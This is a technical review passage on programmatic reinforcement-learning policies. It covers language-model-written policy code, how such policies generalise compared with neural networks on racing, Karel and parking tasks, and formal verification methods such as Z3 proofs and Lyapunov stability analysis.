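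A model can do still better if it can read the simulator's source code. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave this code to Codex, a coding agent running the current model gpt-6-astra. Its policies beat a standard algorithm such as PPO in 15 of 16 tasks. In a MiniGrid task also called DoorKey, they reached 80% success after an average of 1,789 steps, while DreamerV3, which learns its own model of the environment, needed 400,000. On BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, they needed an average of 529,773 steps, while PPO needed 633,333.

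These step counts don't account for the environment's source code, the most valuable information the agent received. The agent could read exactly how the environment works, while the other methods had to discover it by trial and error. The comparison is therefore useful for people with a readable simulator, but it is of little use for predicting results on a physical robot whose dynamics nobody has written down. When Codex had to work from recorded data, its policies averaged 59.9 on MuJoCo locomotion, against 80.6 for the best conventional method. On dexterous hand tasks they averaged 17.4, against 34.8 for behaviour cloning.

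The policies also differ in how readable they are. In a StarCraft battle, one policy makes a long-range unit retreat when an enemy fighter comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 just after the unit has attacked. A person can check this rule easily. For half-cheetah, the agent fitted a kernel regression, a statistical model that predicts the action from recorded examples. PromptPO's policies for the grid worlds ran a planning algorithm at every step. All of these policies are code, but a person can't tell directly from the code what the half-cheetah and grid-world policies will do.

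The longest task so far is Craftax, a survival game with nine floors and up to 100,000 actions per episode. In *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (Gallego, 2026), Codex with gpt-6-astra and Claude Code with claude-opus-5-5 developed a policy in C. With only whole-episode results as feedback, the average return rose from 56 to 84, but the policy reached the last floor in 0.29% of 2,048 new worlds. More detailed feedback raised this to 50.49%. The agents first received the pass rate for each floor, and later compared old and new code by running both from saved mid-game positions.

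Those comparisons count how often the agent reaches the last floor, because success at the next step can be misleading. Suppose one way of fetching food succeeds 90% of the time but leaves the agent so weak that it then has only a 20% chance of reaching the last floor. Its value is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Another way succeeds 80% of the time and leaves the agent with a 50% chance, so its value is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Across the agents' edits, effects on reaching the next floor correlated negatively with effects on reaching the last one.

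This method needs a policy that sometimes succeeds. An agent that started from nothing with the most advanced feedback never reached the last floor, so it had no successes to compare its 31 edits against. The result also comes from a single line of development. Gallego chose when to introduce each kind of feedback, so the result doesn't show that the agents could have managed the whole process alone.

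Gallego then separated a later version of the policy into fixed knowledge of the game and a strategy of 149 rules. Another model, gpt-6.1-sol, wrote Python programs that turn a list of goals into a new strategy without calling a language model for each task. Gallego developed five of these programs on tasks with two to four stages. The strategies they produced completed 67% of tasks with seven or eight stages, compared with 17% for the old strategy with added protection for the resources it had to keep.

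### Policies that read each other

When several agents interact, each one's best policy depends on what the others do. An agent can learn what another does from its source code, but almost nothing from a network's weights. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, show a language model the other agent's code and ask it to write the best response. The model revises its program using the game score and a set of unit tests. They report success on simple coordination games and on a grid world in which agents gather food together.

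The idea comes from program equilibrium, a branch of game theory in which players submit programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues replace the proof with a language model's interpretation of the code, which can be wrong but can be used on more programs. They do this partly because no method can produce such proofs for arbitrary programs.

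### The cost for verification

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program in a general-purpose language whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A tool can still prove the property for many programs, but for others it must stop without an answer or run forever.

A small language can avoid this problem. A fixed Karel grid has finitely many combinations of robot position, markers, program line and loop count. A checker can follow a program from any starting position until the program either stops or repeats an earlier combination, in which case it will loop forever. Python offers no such guarantee, because its data can grow indefinitely and library calls can run code that the checker can't analyze.

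Many generated policies barely use this freedom. The excerpt from the lunar lander's policy contains no loops and only compares numbers with thresholds, so an SMT solver could easily analyse it. Proving that the lander touches down safely would also require a specification and a model of the lander's motion. Guo and colleagues write that people can formally verify the code, but don't attempt it. Hu, Tong and colleagues likewise call MLES's policies verifiable, but support their claims with test scores and readable examples. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), an earlier paper by Gallego on games between several agents, a parser blocks dangerous operations such as network access, and a 50-step trial run catches crashes. These checks protect the computer that runs the code, but don't show that the policy behaves well.

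| System | Language model | Policy language | Evidence about behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-guided search | GPT-4 Turbo | Karel | Runs from 32 starting positions |
| MLES | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini | Python | Test episodes |
| EvoControl | GPT-4o | Python | Test episodes |
| PromptPO | Gemini 3 Pro | Python | Test episodes |
| Policies from source code | gpt-6-astra | General code | Test episodes |
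| Craftax | gpt-6-astra, claude-opus-5-5 | C, later C++ and rules | Test episodes; the rules matched the earlier program in 15.6 million decisions |
| Steel rolling | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Python | Proofs of three properties, plus tests |

The exception is the steel-rolling study, *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026), in which Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write policies that roll a hot slab to a target thickness in several passes. Their best program scored 55.5, against 41.0 for three simple handwritten rules. They then translated the code of 174 programs into constraints for Z3, an SMT solver. For every program, Z3 proved that any action the code returns requests a reduction that is not negative, does not exceed the limit for one pass and does not take the slab below its target thickness.

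Other properties were harder to prove. One was that a thicker slab should never get a smaller reduction. Z3 could neither prove nor disprove this for any program, because each one reads an array of permitted actions that the translator can't handle. An earlier version of the translator kept outdated values for code it couldn't handle, and so falsely "proved" the property for 63 programs, including the best one. Random tests on 207 inputs also missed a violation in the best program.

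The three proven properties did not cover some important failures. They limit what the program requests, but not the resulting forces. Across 81 test scenarios, the best program exceeded a force or torque limit 13 times, compared with 4 for the handwritten rules. It could also get stuck. In one case, the slab was 5.400015 mm thick, the target was 2 mm and the largest permitted reduction was 3.4 mm. The remaining 3.400015 mm was slightly too much for one final pass, so the program requested a reduction of about 0.5 mm instead. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the program repeated the same request until the episode ended. This violated none of the three properties, and Siboni and colleagues had not specified that the program must make progress.

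One response is to have the language model write in a language designed for proofs. *MAGS* (2026) translates generated code into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and returns failed proofs to the model for repair. It covers general software, not learned policies, but the same method could apply to policy code if someone can state the required properties.

Another response is to check the policy's behaviour without analysing its code. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), Gross has a language model write the weights of a neural network directly. Given a probabilistic model of the environment, a tool called Storm calculates the exact probability that the policy meets a requirement. In all 18 runs on three environments, the first version of the policy achieved the best possible probability. The policies are unreadable,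 but the guarantees about them are stronger than those most of the other studies provide for their Python programs. The method requires an explicit model of the environment that is small enough for Storm to analyse.

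## Do programs act as well as neural networks, in training and in new conditions?

A program may earn a lower return than a neural network on the training task but do better when conditions change, so the two comparisons need separate evidence. Performance in training and in new conditions is also linked, because a policy that exploits every feature of one race track may fail on another.

### Return on the training task

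On CG-Speedway-1, the easier track, the first racing programs lapped 13% slower than the neural network used to train them. On Aalborg they lapped 45% slower. The gap in reward was smaller. Verma and colleagues found that the program earned about 3% less reward per time step than the network on CG-Speedway-1 (an average of 115.32 against 118.39) and 23% less on Aalborg (54.91 against 71.23). The reward also depends on the car's angle and its distance from the centre line, so on CG-Speedway-1 the program presumably made up most of the difference by driving straighter or closer to the middle.

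Later methods performed nearly as well as neural networks on small tasks such as MountainCar and DoorKey. On Atari and simulated robots, the small policies that Kohler and colleagues distilled did worse on average than their teachers.

Language models have since produced much better programs for some Atari games. In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote a Python controller for each of six games and revised it after every episode, for 20 episodes. The programs beat PPO networks, which had trained for 20 million steps, on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, but lost to them on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. Most of the programs needed fewer than 60,000 steps.

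A single revision could make a large difference. One Pong program steered the paddle towards the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The model changed two things:

```
before: target = ball.y                  hold still within 8 pixels
after:  target = ball.y + 5 * ball.dy    hold still within 4 pixels
```

If the ball is at 100 and its height changes by 3 pixels per step, the new target is 115. The score rose from −8 to +18, out of a possible 21.

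These scores probably overstate how well the programs perform. Ahmed and colleagues report the median, over three runs, of each run's best episode out of 20, which favours lucky episodes. Revisions also often made the programs worse, and 72% of episodes scored below the best program found so far in the same run. A separate tool gives the programs a list of objects on the screen with their positions and velocities, so they don't have to learn to extract these from the image.

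For MuJoCo robots, Ahmed and colleagues use the language model to write short formulas that compute useful quantities, including sine waves that can set the rhythm of a gait. A random search then fits the weights that turn these quantities into joint torques. On six of ten tasks, the controllers scored higher than a planner that had access to the true simulator. The formulas are readable, but much of the behaviour depends on a table of fitted weights.

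A fair comparison would give the program and the network the same observations, the same number of environment steps and the same rule for choosing which policy to report. Many comparisons don't match at least one of these. *EliteTable* (2026), which presents another system for revising policy code, includes no matched comparison with neural training but says one is necessary.

### How large an optimal program must be

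*Programmatic Reinforcement Learning: Navigating Gridworlds* (Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon, 2025) proves that, in one class of gridworlds, a program can act very well without being enormous. The world is a square made up of convex polygons, called regions, each of which allows movement only in certain directions. The agent must reach a target region in as few moves as possible, where each move is a straight line within one region.

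In one example, five regions force the agent to spiral inwards. Leaving out a rule about which end of each diagonal to aim for, the optimal program is:

```
do:
    from the lower-left diagonal:  go to the target if it is in reach,
                                   else to the lower-right diagonal
    from the lower-right diagonal: go to the upper-right diagonal
    from the upper-right diagonal: go to the upper-left diagonal
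    from the upper-left diagonal:  go to the lower-left diagonal
until at the target's edge
```

A list of moves would get longer with every turn of the spiral, but this program stays the same length. In general, a world with R regions has at most R² edges, and the program needs at most one such loop per edge. The m-th loop contains at most 12m instructions, so the whole program has at most

12·(1 + 2 + … + R²) = 6R²(R² + 1)

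instructions, which grows in proportion to R⁴. For five regions the bound is 3,900 instructions, far more than the spiral needs.

In these worlds, a suitable language loses nothing compared with a network. But the bound assumes each coordinate takes a fixed amount of space, and exact coordinates may need more on longer paths. The method also builds the program from a complete map of a deterministic world, so it doesn't show that an agent could learn the program from reward. Shabadi and colleagues add that the claim of better generalisation needs further theoretical and experimental study.

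### New tracks and blocked sensors

The original evidence that programs generalise better than networks came from racing. Verma and colleagues took programs and networks trained on one track and ran them on four others of similar difficulty. The programs finished on all four, while the networks crashed on every one. On Ruudskogen the networks averaged 3,232 metres, just short of the 3,274-metre lap.

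Verma and colleagues also blocked the engine speed and track position sensors at random during a race. They chose these sensors because the programs depend on them, which should have put the programs at a disadvantage. With a 50% chance of blocking, the program drove 1,976 metres on CG-Speedway-1 before crashing, and the network drove 21. On Aalborg, the program drove 1,477 metres and the network 71. With a 90% chance, the program drove only 200 and 287 metres on the two tracks, but the network drove no more than 20 on either.

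The difference is large, but its cause is unclear. The networks had trained with working sensors, so an empty reading was unlike anything in their training data. Training a network with randomly failing sensors would show how much of the difference comes from the program's form.

In the PROPEL experiments, Verma and colleagues also ran every policy on the four tracks it hadn't trained on. The table gives median lap times in seconds, first for programs and then for networks. "Crash" again means more than half of the runs crashed.

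| Trained on | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | – | 124 / crash | crash / crash | crash / crash | crash / crash |
| E-Road | 102 / 92 | – | crash / crash | crash / crash | crash / crash |
| Aalborg | 201 / 91 | 228 / crash | – | 217 / crash | crash / crash |
| Ruudskogen | 131 / crash | 135 / crash | crash / crash | – | crash / crash |
| Alpine-2 | 222 / crash | 231 / crash | 184 / crash | crash / crash | – |

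The programs succeeded on 10 of the 20 pairs and the networks on 2. But most networks never learned to drive Ruudskogen or Alpine-2, so the last two rows are weak evidence of how well networks transfer. On the other 12 pairs, the programs succeeded on five and the networks on two, and the networks were faster on those two. The cutoff also makes the networks look worse on some pairs. Ten of the 25 networks trained on Aalborg crashed on Aalborg itself, so only three more had to fail on another track for that pair to be marked "crash".

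Programs trained on the two easiest tracks, G-Track and E-Road, crashed on all three harder ones. The programs that transferred best were trained on hard tracks and drove slowly. Programs trained on Aalborg took 201 seconds on G-Track, while those trained on G-Track itself took 94.

### Retraining the networks

Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that slow driving, and not the program form, explained the original racing result. They tested this by changing the networks' reward, which at each step is

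β·V·cos(θ) − V·|sin(θ)| − V·|d|,

where V is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track and d its distance from the centre line. The original reward uses β = 1, and the cautious version uses β = 0.5.

Every term contains V, so driving faster raises or lowers the reward depending on the car's angle and position. Suppose the angle is 0.2 radians and d is 0.4. With β = 1, the reward is 0.98V − 0.20V − 0.40V = 0.38V, so driving faster earns more. With β = 0.5, it is 0.49V − 0.20V − 0.40V = −0.11V, so the car does better to slow down until it is straighter or nearer the middle.

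The table shows average lap times. The last column counts the cautious networks that finished. For the new tracks, it includes only networks that had learned the training track.

| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| CG Track 2 | 1:40 | crash | 1:48 | 10 of 13 |
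| E-Road | 1:51 | crash | 1:54 | 9 of 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crash | 3:13 | 4 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crash | 2:46 | 4 of 4 |

Neural policies can evidently transfer between these tracks. Of the networks that learned the easy track, 76% finished one new track and 69% finished the other. The four networks that learned Aalborg finished both of their new tracks, faster than the programs did. Most networks never learned their training track, but a user would notice that before trying them on another, so the main drawback is extra training.

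Speed may not be the whole explanation, because the programs drove faster than the cautious networks on CG-Speedway-1, yet all three programs finished both new tracks. Three programs are too few to be sure, though. If each had the networks' 10-in-13 chance of finishing CG Track 2, all three would still finish it 46% of the time. Rajabpour and colleagues also reused the 2018 results for the original reward instead of retraining those networks with their own settings, so other differences in training may have contributed.

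### Larger Karel grids

Rajabpour and colleagues also tested the claim that LEAPS's programs keep working on much larger grids. LEAPS learns Karel programs on 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 grids, and the test grids are 100 × 100. Earlier comparisons used either a network that received the whole grid or a recurrent network, which has a learned memory, with the same perceptions as the programs. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a plain network those perceptions plus its last action. Each entry shows the average return on the small grid, then on the large one.

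| Policy | StairClimber | Maze | TopOff | FourCorner | Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAPS program | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.45 → 0.00 |
| Network, whole grid | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 |
| Recurrent network | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.32 → 0.02 |
| Plain network, last action | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

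The plain network scored 1.00 on four of the five tasks at both sizes, better than LEAPS. A policy that sees only the neighbouring cells can't depend on the size of the grid, and in Maze it can learn to follow the right-hand wall. The last action gives the policy a little memory, which it needs on the stairs because the robot's surroundings can look the same going up and going down.

Limited input wasn't enough, since the recurrent network also had it and still failed. Training also required a careful choice of settings. Rajabpour and colleagues searched 216 combinations and report that four, besides the one they chose, generalised fully on four tasks.

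The winning network is hardly more complex than a program. One of Karel's five perceptions is the opposite of another, so only 16 combinations are possible. With five possible last actions, the network has about 80 possible inputs, and a table with one row for each could replace it. In this benchmark, neural and programmatic policies can represent quite similar sets of behaviours.

Every method failed at Harvester on the large grid. The step limit may have made a perfect score impossible, because picking up a marker in each of nearly 10,000 cells takes almost 20,000 actions and the limit was 10,000. A good policy could still have scored about 0.5, so the limit doesn't explain a score of 0.04.

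### Tighter parking spaces

The parking results were less clear. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines using Inala and colleagues' method, and 15 networks using DQN, which learns the value of each action. The gap between the parked cars was 12.0 to 13.5 units in training and 11.0 to 12.0 in the test. The state machines' success rate fell from 26% to 16%, and the networks' fell from 86% to 18%.

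The networks were still slightly better on average in the test, although their performance had fallen far more since training. But someone choosing a policy would probably use the training results rather than pick one at random. Two of the 30 state machines solved all 100 training cases, and two solved all 100 test cases. Six of the 15 networks solved every training case, but none solved every test case. A perfect training record was therefore a poor guide for choosing a network. It may be a better guide for state machines, although two successes are very little evidence.

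The methods also started with different information. Inala and colleagues' method uses the equations of motion to plan, while DQN learned from a reward that Rajabpour and colleagues designed for this experiment.

### Why the networks had failed

Rajabpour and colleagues give two reasons for the earlier failures. A network with many inputs may learn correlations that hold only in training. A network is also better at maximising the training reward, so it may drive as fast as the training track allows and never learn to slow down for sharp bends. They suspect racing programs would fail on new tracks too if a search could optimise them equally well.

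The PROPEL results offer some support for this suspicion. PROPEL's programs lapped Aalborg faster than the 2018 program, in 147 seconds rather than 159, but most of them crashed on Alpine-2, where the 2018 programs had finished. However, the two experiments measured lap times differently, and the earlier one had only three runs.

But the program form may still help indirectly, because a short program can read only a few inputs. The acceleration program for TORCS reads just two sensors. With a network, someone has to decide which inputs to remove. This advantage disappears in Karel, because the language's designers had already chosen the perceptions.

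### A maze that needs a map

If these benchmarks are too easy for networks, a better one should require something networks struggle to learn. Rajabpour and colleagues propose a sparse maze with corridors two cells wide, where following a wall no longer works and the agent must remember where it has been. They compare a recurrent network with a program from FunSearch, which evolves code with a language model.

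After 21 rounds, FunSearch had produced a program that performs breadth-first search. This algorithm examines all cells one step from the start, then all cells two steps away, and so on until it finds the goal. It uses a queue to keep track of the cells it still has to examine. The program scored 1.00 on mazes of 20 × 20 and 100 × 100. The recurrent networks averaged 0.09 and 0.11 over 30 training runs.

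The FunSearch result comes from a single run and, more seriously, the program apparently had more information than the network. Rajabpour and colleagues describe an agent that senses only the cells around it, and note that breadth-first search assumes the agent can jump between distant cells. FunSearch's program avoids jumping by reading the complete wall map and the goal's position and planning the whole route before moving. The prompt had explained how to get this information. The network apparently received only the local perceptions and its last action. The test therefore compares planning with a map to exploring without one, although Rajabpour and colleagues criticise earlier work for using unequal inputs.

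A fairer test would give the map to both policies or to neither. The program might well win if both had the map, since the network that saw the whole grid scored 0.00 on the large version of the ordinary Maze. Without a map, a language model would have to write a program that explores as it moves, which is harder.

### Can the policy be expressed, and can training find it?

A year later, in *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues drew on these findings to propose that a form of policy will generalise if it can express a policy that works in the new setting and if the search can find that policy. They argue that programs and networks met the first condition in all three benchmarks, and that their changes to training helped the networks meet the second. They also now claim that networks can match or exceed programs on all three, whereas in 2025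 they judged that programs generalised slightly better in parking.

The conditions help diagnose failures. A decision tree without memory can't express a solution to StairClimber, so more training won't help. The Karel language can express a solution to Harvester, but LEAPS didn't find one. Finding the right policy is especially hard when another policy gets more reward in training, as the fast racing networks did. The conditions are close to true by definition, though, and they don't predict which form will do better on a new task.

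*Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) describes the same conflict in planning problems. Its networks process objects and the relations between them, and the remaining failures come partly from limits on what such networks can express. They also come from a trade-off between solving every problem and solving each one optimally, since in some domains no policy can do both.

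A program that beats the 2018 racing networks on new tracks may not beat newer networks designed to adapt. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) trained one network to race 100 unseen vehicles in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic driving simulator, without giving it an explicit description of each vehicle.

Programs may have a different advantage when conditions change, because a person can keep a program's structure and adjust only its numbers. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird must flap through gaps between pipes. They took three controllers written for the normal game and ran them under eight changes to its physics. Without adjustment, all three survived to the 20,000-step limit under stronger gravity, added drag, a mid-game increase in gravity and a narrower gap. A controller failed in five other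 cases, and refitting its constants restored full survival in three. When gravity pointed upwards, none of the constants they tried worked, because the program needed a different structure.

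## How is a policy proved to be safe?

A test shows how a policy behaved in the cases tried. A policy that loses one game in twenty will win fifty test games in a row about 8% of the time. The goal of formal verification is to prove that a policy meets a requirement in every case, including the rare ones that tests miss.

A proof needs a specification, which states exactly what must or must not happen. Most proofs also need a model of the environment, usually equations for how the state changes after each action. Because positions and speeds can take infinitely many values, the method has to cover all states without trying them one by one. Even a valid proof can miss failures if the specification is incomplete or the model is wrong. Siboni and colleagues' steel-rolling program met all three of its proven properties but still got stuck, because nobody had specified that it must make progress.

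A solver receives the policy and the property. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), it produces a counterexample (a case where the policy breaks the property), a guarantee, or a list of the unsafe regions of the state space.

### Writing the specification

Many requirements in control take one of two forms. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, a paper on proofs for decision trees, define them roughly as follows, where n is the number of steps that the proof covers:

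- Invariance: from every starting state, the state is safe at every step up to n.
- Reachability: from every starting state, the state is in the goal set at some step up to n.

"The pole never falls" is an invariance property, and "the car reaches the top of the hill within 200 steps" is a reachability property. A policy must often satisfy both kinds of property, since a car can avoid crashing by staying parked and so fail to reach its destination.

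Longer requirements need a richer notation. Linear temporal logic adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of an office robot:

```
always eventually (in office 1)  and  always eventually (in office 2)
and always (if the conference room is busy, the robot is not in it)
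and eventually (in the break room)
```

"Always eventually" means that at every moment another visit is still to come, so the robot must keep returning to both offices. A related notation, signal temporal logic, adds numbers and time limits, as in "for the first ten seconds, the tilt stays below 0.2". It also measures the margin by which a run meets or misses the requirement.

Manganaris and colleagues distinguish proof from falsification, which only searches for a safety violation. Falsification needs fewer assumptions and works on larger systems, but failing to find a violation does not prove that the policy is safe.

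### Proofs about the policy alone

Some properties concern only which action the policy chooses for each input, so proving them doesn't require a model of the environment. A property such as "never crashes" also depends on what each action does to the state, so it is a property of the closed loop, which is the policy and its environment together.

Local robustness is a property of the policy alone. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani and colleagues call a policy ε-robust at a state if its action stays the same when every reading changes by up to ε. Consider this tree for a Pong paddle, where the offset is how far the ball is to the right of the paddle:

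```
if offset <= 3:    stay
elif height <= 5:  move right
else:              stay
```

Suppose the offset is 2 and the height is 9, so the paddle stays. To reach the "move right" leaf, the offset must rise by just over 1 and the height must fall by 4. The distance to a leaf is the larger of the two changes, so this leaf is 4 away. The last leaf is 1 away, but its action is also "stay", so it doesn't affect the robustness. The tree's robustness at this state is therefore 4. If the offset is 5 and the height is 4, the paddle moves right. The first leaf is then 2 away and the last leaf is 1 away, so the robustness is the smaller distance, 1.

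For each leaf with a different action, a linear program finds the smallest ε that reaches it, and the smallest of these values is the robustness. The published formula for the linear program has "max" instead of "min", which must be a misprint, because any ε large enough to reach the leaf can be made larger, so there would be no maximum.

Bastani and colleagues calculated the robustness of their 769-node tree for Atari Pong at five random states and got values between 0.5 and 2.8. They chose this property mainly because they had no equations for the Atari game. Robustness is a weak substitute for safety, because a policy that never moves the paddle is perfectly robust but soon misses the ball. A good policy also has to change its action at some point, and it can't be robust in states close to that change.

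The proofs for racing programs also cover only the policy. Verma and colleagues proved a smoothness bound for the TORCS acceleration program described earlier. If the recent changes in engine speed add up to less than 0.006, the program's output changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. The program is simple enough for a person to check this bound by hand. Its three terms have coefficients of 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79, so the engine speed can change the output by at most 52.77 × 0.006 = 0.32. If the car enters or leaves the narrow band around the centre line at the same moment, the target jumps by 0.04. This adds 3.97 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 5 × 0.04 = 0.16, for a total of 0.48.

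The condition is so strict that a rise in engine speed from 0.39 to 0.40 in one step breaks it, and the bound then no longer applies. Verma and colleagues proved that a steering program's output changes by less than 0.11 if the recent changes in track position add up to less than 0.006.

In the PROPEL experiments, Verma and colleagues used the SMT solver Z3 to prove a similar property of a newer acceleration program in 0.49 seconds: if the changes in engine speed add up to less than 0.003, the output changes by less than 0.63. The proven bound is rather loose, since the same calculation by hand gives a bound of about 0.39, assuming that the integral term again sums five readings.

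Verma and colleagues also proved limits on the outputs of the original programs. If the engine speed is between 0 and 1 and the track position between −1 and 1, acceleration stays between −54.53 and 53.03, and steering between −101.08 and 101.08. They say these bounds are not very useful, because the simulator clips both actions to fixed ranges. Most of the range for acceleration comes from the derivative term, which would reach 48.79 if the engine speed fell from 1 to 0 in a single step. Such a drop is physically unrealistic, but the proof can't exclude it without a model of the car.

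### A paddle that never misses

The clearest closed-loop proof is for a toy version of Pong. A ball bounces without friction off the top and sides of the screen and off a paddle at the bottom. The state is five numbers: the ball's position (x, y), its velocity and the paddle's position. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, and the policy loses if the ball reaches the bottom 4 or more units from the paddle's centre.

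The proof must show that the policy never loses, however long the game lasts. A formula can only describe a limited number of steps, so Bastani and colleagues use an inductive invariant, a condition that, if it holds once, must hold again later. Their invariant is that a ball in the upper half of the screen will be in the upper half again within 40 steps. They assume the ball moves vertically by at least 1 unit per step, and its longest trip down and back up is 2 × 20 units, so the trip takes at most 40 steps. A missed ball ends the game and never returns, so if the ball returns, the policy has not lost. The same argument then applies again, so a proof about 40 steps covers a game of any length.

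The next task is to write the game as a formula. The ball moves in a straight line between bounces, and each leaf of the tree has a fixed action. The state space therefore splits into regions, and within each region the next state is a linear function of the current one. In one region, for example, the tree moves the paddle right and the ball touches nothing, so each position changes by a fixed step or by the ball's velocity. In another, the ball hits a side wall and its horizontal velocity changes sign. For each time step t, the formula is

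(if s_{t−1} is in region 1, then s_t = F₁(s_{t−1})) and (if s_{t−1} is in region 2, then s_t = F₂(s_{t−1})) and …,

where s_t is the state at step t and F₁, F₂ and so on are the linear functions.

The published version joins these implications with "or", which is too weak. An implication is true whenever its "if" part is false, so when the ball is in region 1, the implication for region 2 is automatically true. With "or", that alone would make the whole line true, no matter where the ball went next. With "and", the implication for region 1 also has to hold, and it determines the next state.

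The full claim is that if the ball starts in the upper half and all 40 of these formulas hold, the ball is in the upper half again at one of the 40 steps. To prove it, Bastani and colleagues have Z3 search for a start in the upper half followed by 40 valid steps in which the ball never returns there. If Z3 finds such a sequence, the policy can lose the game. If Z3 shows that none exists, the policy never loses. Z3 considers combinations of regions and checks whether their linear inequalities contradict each other, so it doesn't need to try individual states. One contradiction can rule out many combinations at once.

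Bastani and colleagues also simplified the problem by considering only balls that are moving down and proving that they later move up. Only the paddle can turn such a ball around, so this is enough.

The tree they checked had 31 nodes. Z3 found the flaw mentioned earlier, which perfect test scores had hidden. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Examining this counterexample, they found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added a node at the top of the tree to choose a safer one there. Making the paddle one unit longer also solved the problem, although this changes the game rather than the policy. Z3 then proved that no counterexamples remained for either version. Each check took just under five seconds.

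### Keeping a pole up for ten steps

Cart-pole was harder because Bastani and colleagues had no similar invariant. They wanted to prove that the pole never tilts beyond a set limit while the cart moves to the right, starting from any state whose four readings are all between −0.05 and 0.05. The equations of motion are nonlinear, so they used a linear approximation that is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright. They also limited the proof to the first ten steps. Z3 completed the proof in 1.5 seconds.

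A test episode lasts 200 steps, so this proof covers a twentieth of an episode, and only for an approximation of the cart. Extending it the same way adds another copy of the policy and the equations for every extra step. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) notes that these copies can make the problem intractable when the policy is a network. The alternative it describes is to calculate a rectangle that contains every state reachable within a few steps, then start again from that rectangle.

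König and colleagues apply a similar method to decision trees, one step at a time. Suppose a cart is between 0.2 and 0.6 from a wall, and the policy is "if the distance is above 0.5, move 0.3 closer; otherwise stay". The method splits the range at the tree's cutoff, 0.5. The part from 0.2 to 0.5 doesn't change, and the part from 0.5 to 0.6 moves to between 0.2 and 0.3. Both resulting ranges lie inside the original one, so the cart can never leave it or hit the wall. Usually the new ranges don't all fit inside the original, and the method has to track a growing number of them.

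With several readings, each piece is a box, and a box may include states that the system can't reach. Suppose position and velocity both start between 0 and 1, and each step adds the velocity to the position. The next box has positions from 0 to 2 and velocities from 0 to 1. It includes a position of 0 with a velocity of 1, which the system could only reach from a position of −1, outside the first box. If that state is unsafe, the method may wrongly report the policy as unsafe. A "safe" verdict is still a proof, because the boxes include every state that the system can reach.

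These boxes enclose the true nonlinear motion instead of replacing it with a linear approximation. On CartPole, König and colleagues proved their original trees safe for an average of 63.8 steps. After further training on the states that led to failures, the average rose to at least 92.7 steps. But they could not prove safety for the full 200 steps for any tree with a near-maximal return, and for one such tree they could prove it for only 27 steps. Some of these trees may still be safe, because false alarms are possible.

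### Returning to balance

A pole can stay up for 200 steps while swaying more and more. Stability is a stronger requirement, because the system must return to its balance point after a small disturbance. A perfect score doesn't guarantee stability, so Bastani and colleagues worked with the tree they had distilled from a classical controller.

The standard way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function, a number V(s) that behaves like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If the balance point is s = 0, the function must meet three conditions in some region around it:

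- V(0) = 0.
- V(s) > 0 everywhere else in the region.
- V decreases over time wherever s isn't 0.

For example, suppose a single quantity s changes at the rate −s + s³, and take V = s². The rate of change of V is 2s·(−s + s³) = −2s²·(1 − s²), which is negative whenever s is between −1 and 1 and not 0. The system therefore returns to balance from any start in this range. At s = 2, s changes at the rate +6, so the system moves further away. The proof also gives a region of attraction, the set of starts from which the system is certain to return. This region has the form V(s) ≤ ρ for some constant ρ, because a state that starts below this level can't rise above it while V is falling.

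For cart-pole, V is a weighted sum of squares and products of the four readings. Sum-of-squares optimisation finds the weights. It proves that a polynomial is never negative by rewriting it as a sum of squares. For example, 2x² − 2xy + y² equals x² + (x − y)², so it can't be negative. A similar calculation finds the largest ρ for which the Lyapunov conditions hold. The method requires polynomial equations of motion, so Bastani and colleagues approximated them with fifth-degree polynomials.

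The tree has one test and two leaves, and each leaf sets the force with a linear formula. Close to the balance point only one leaf applies, so the proof needs only that leaf's formula. The proof took 3.9 seconds and showed that the cart and pole return to balance if all four readings start within 0.03 of zero. The ten-step safety proof covered starts within 0.05. Over four readings, the smaller range has 13% of the volume of the larger one, although the true stable region may be larger than the range proved.

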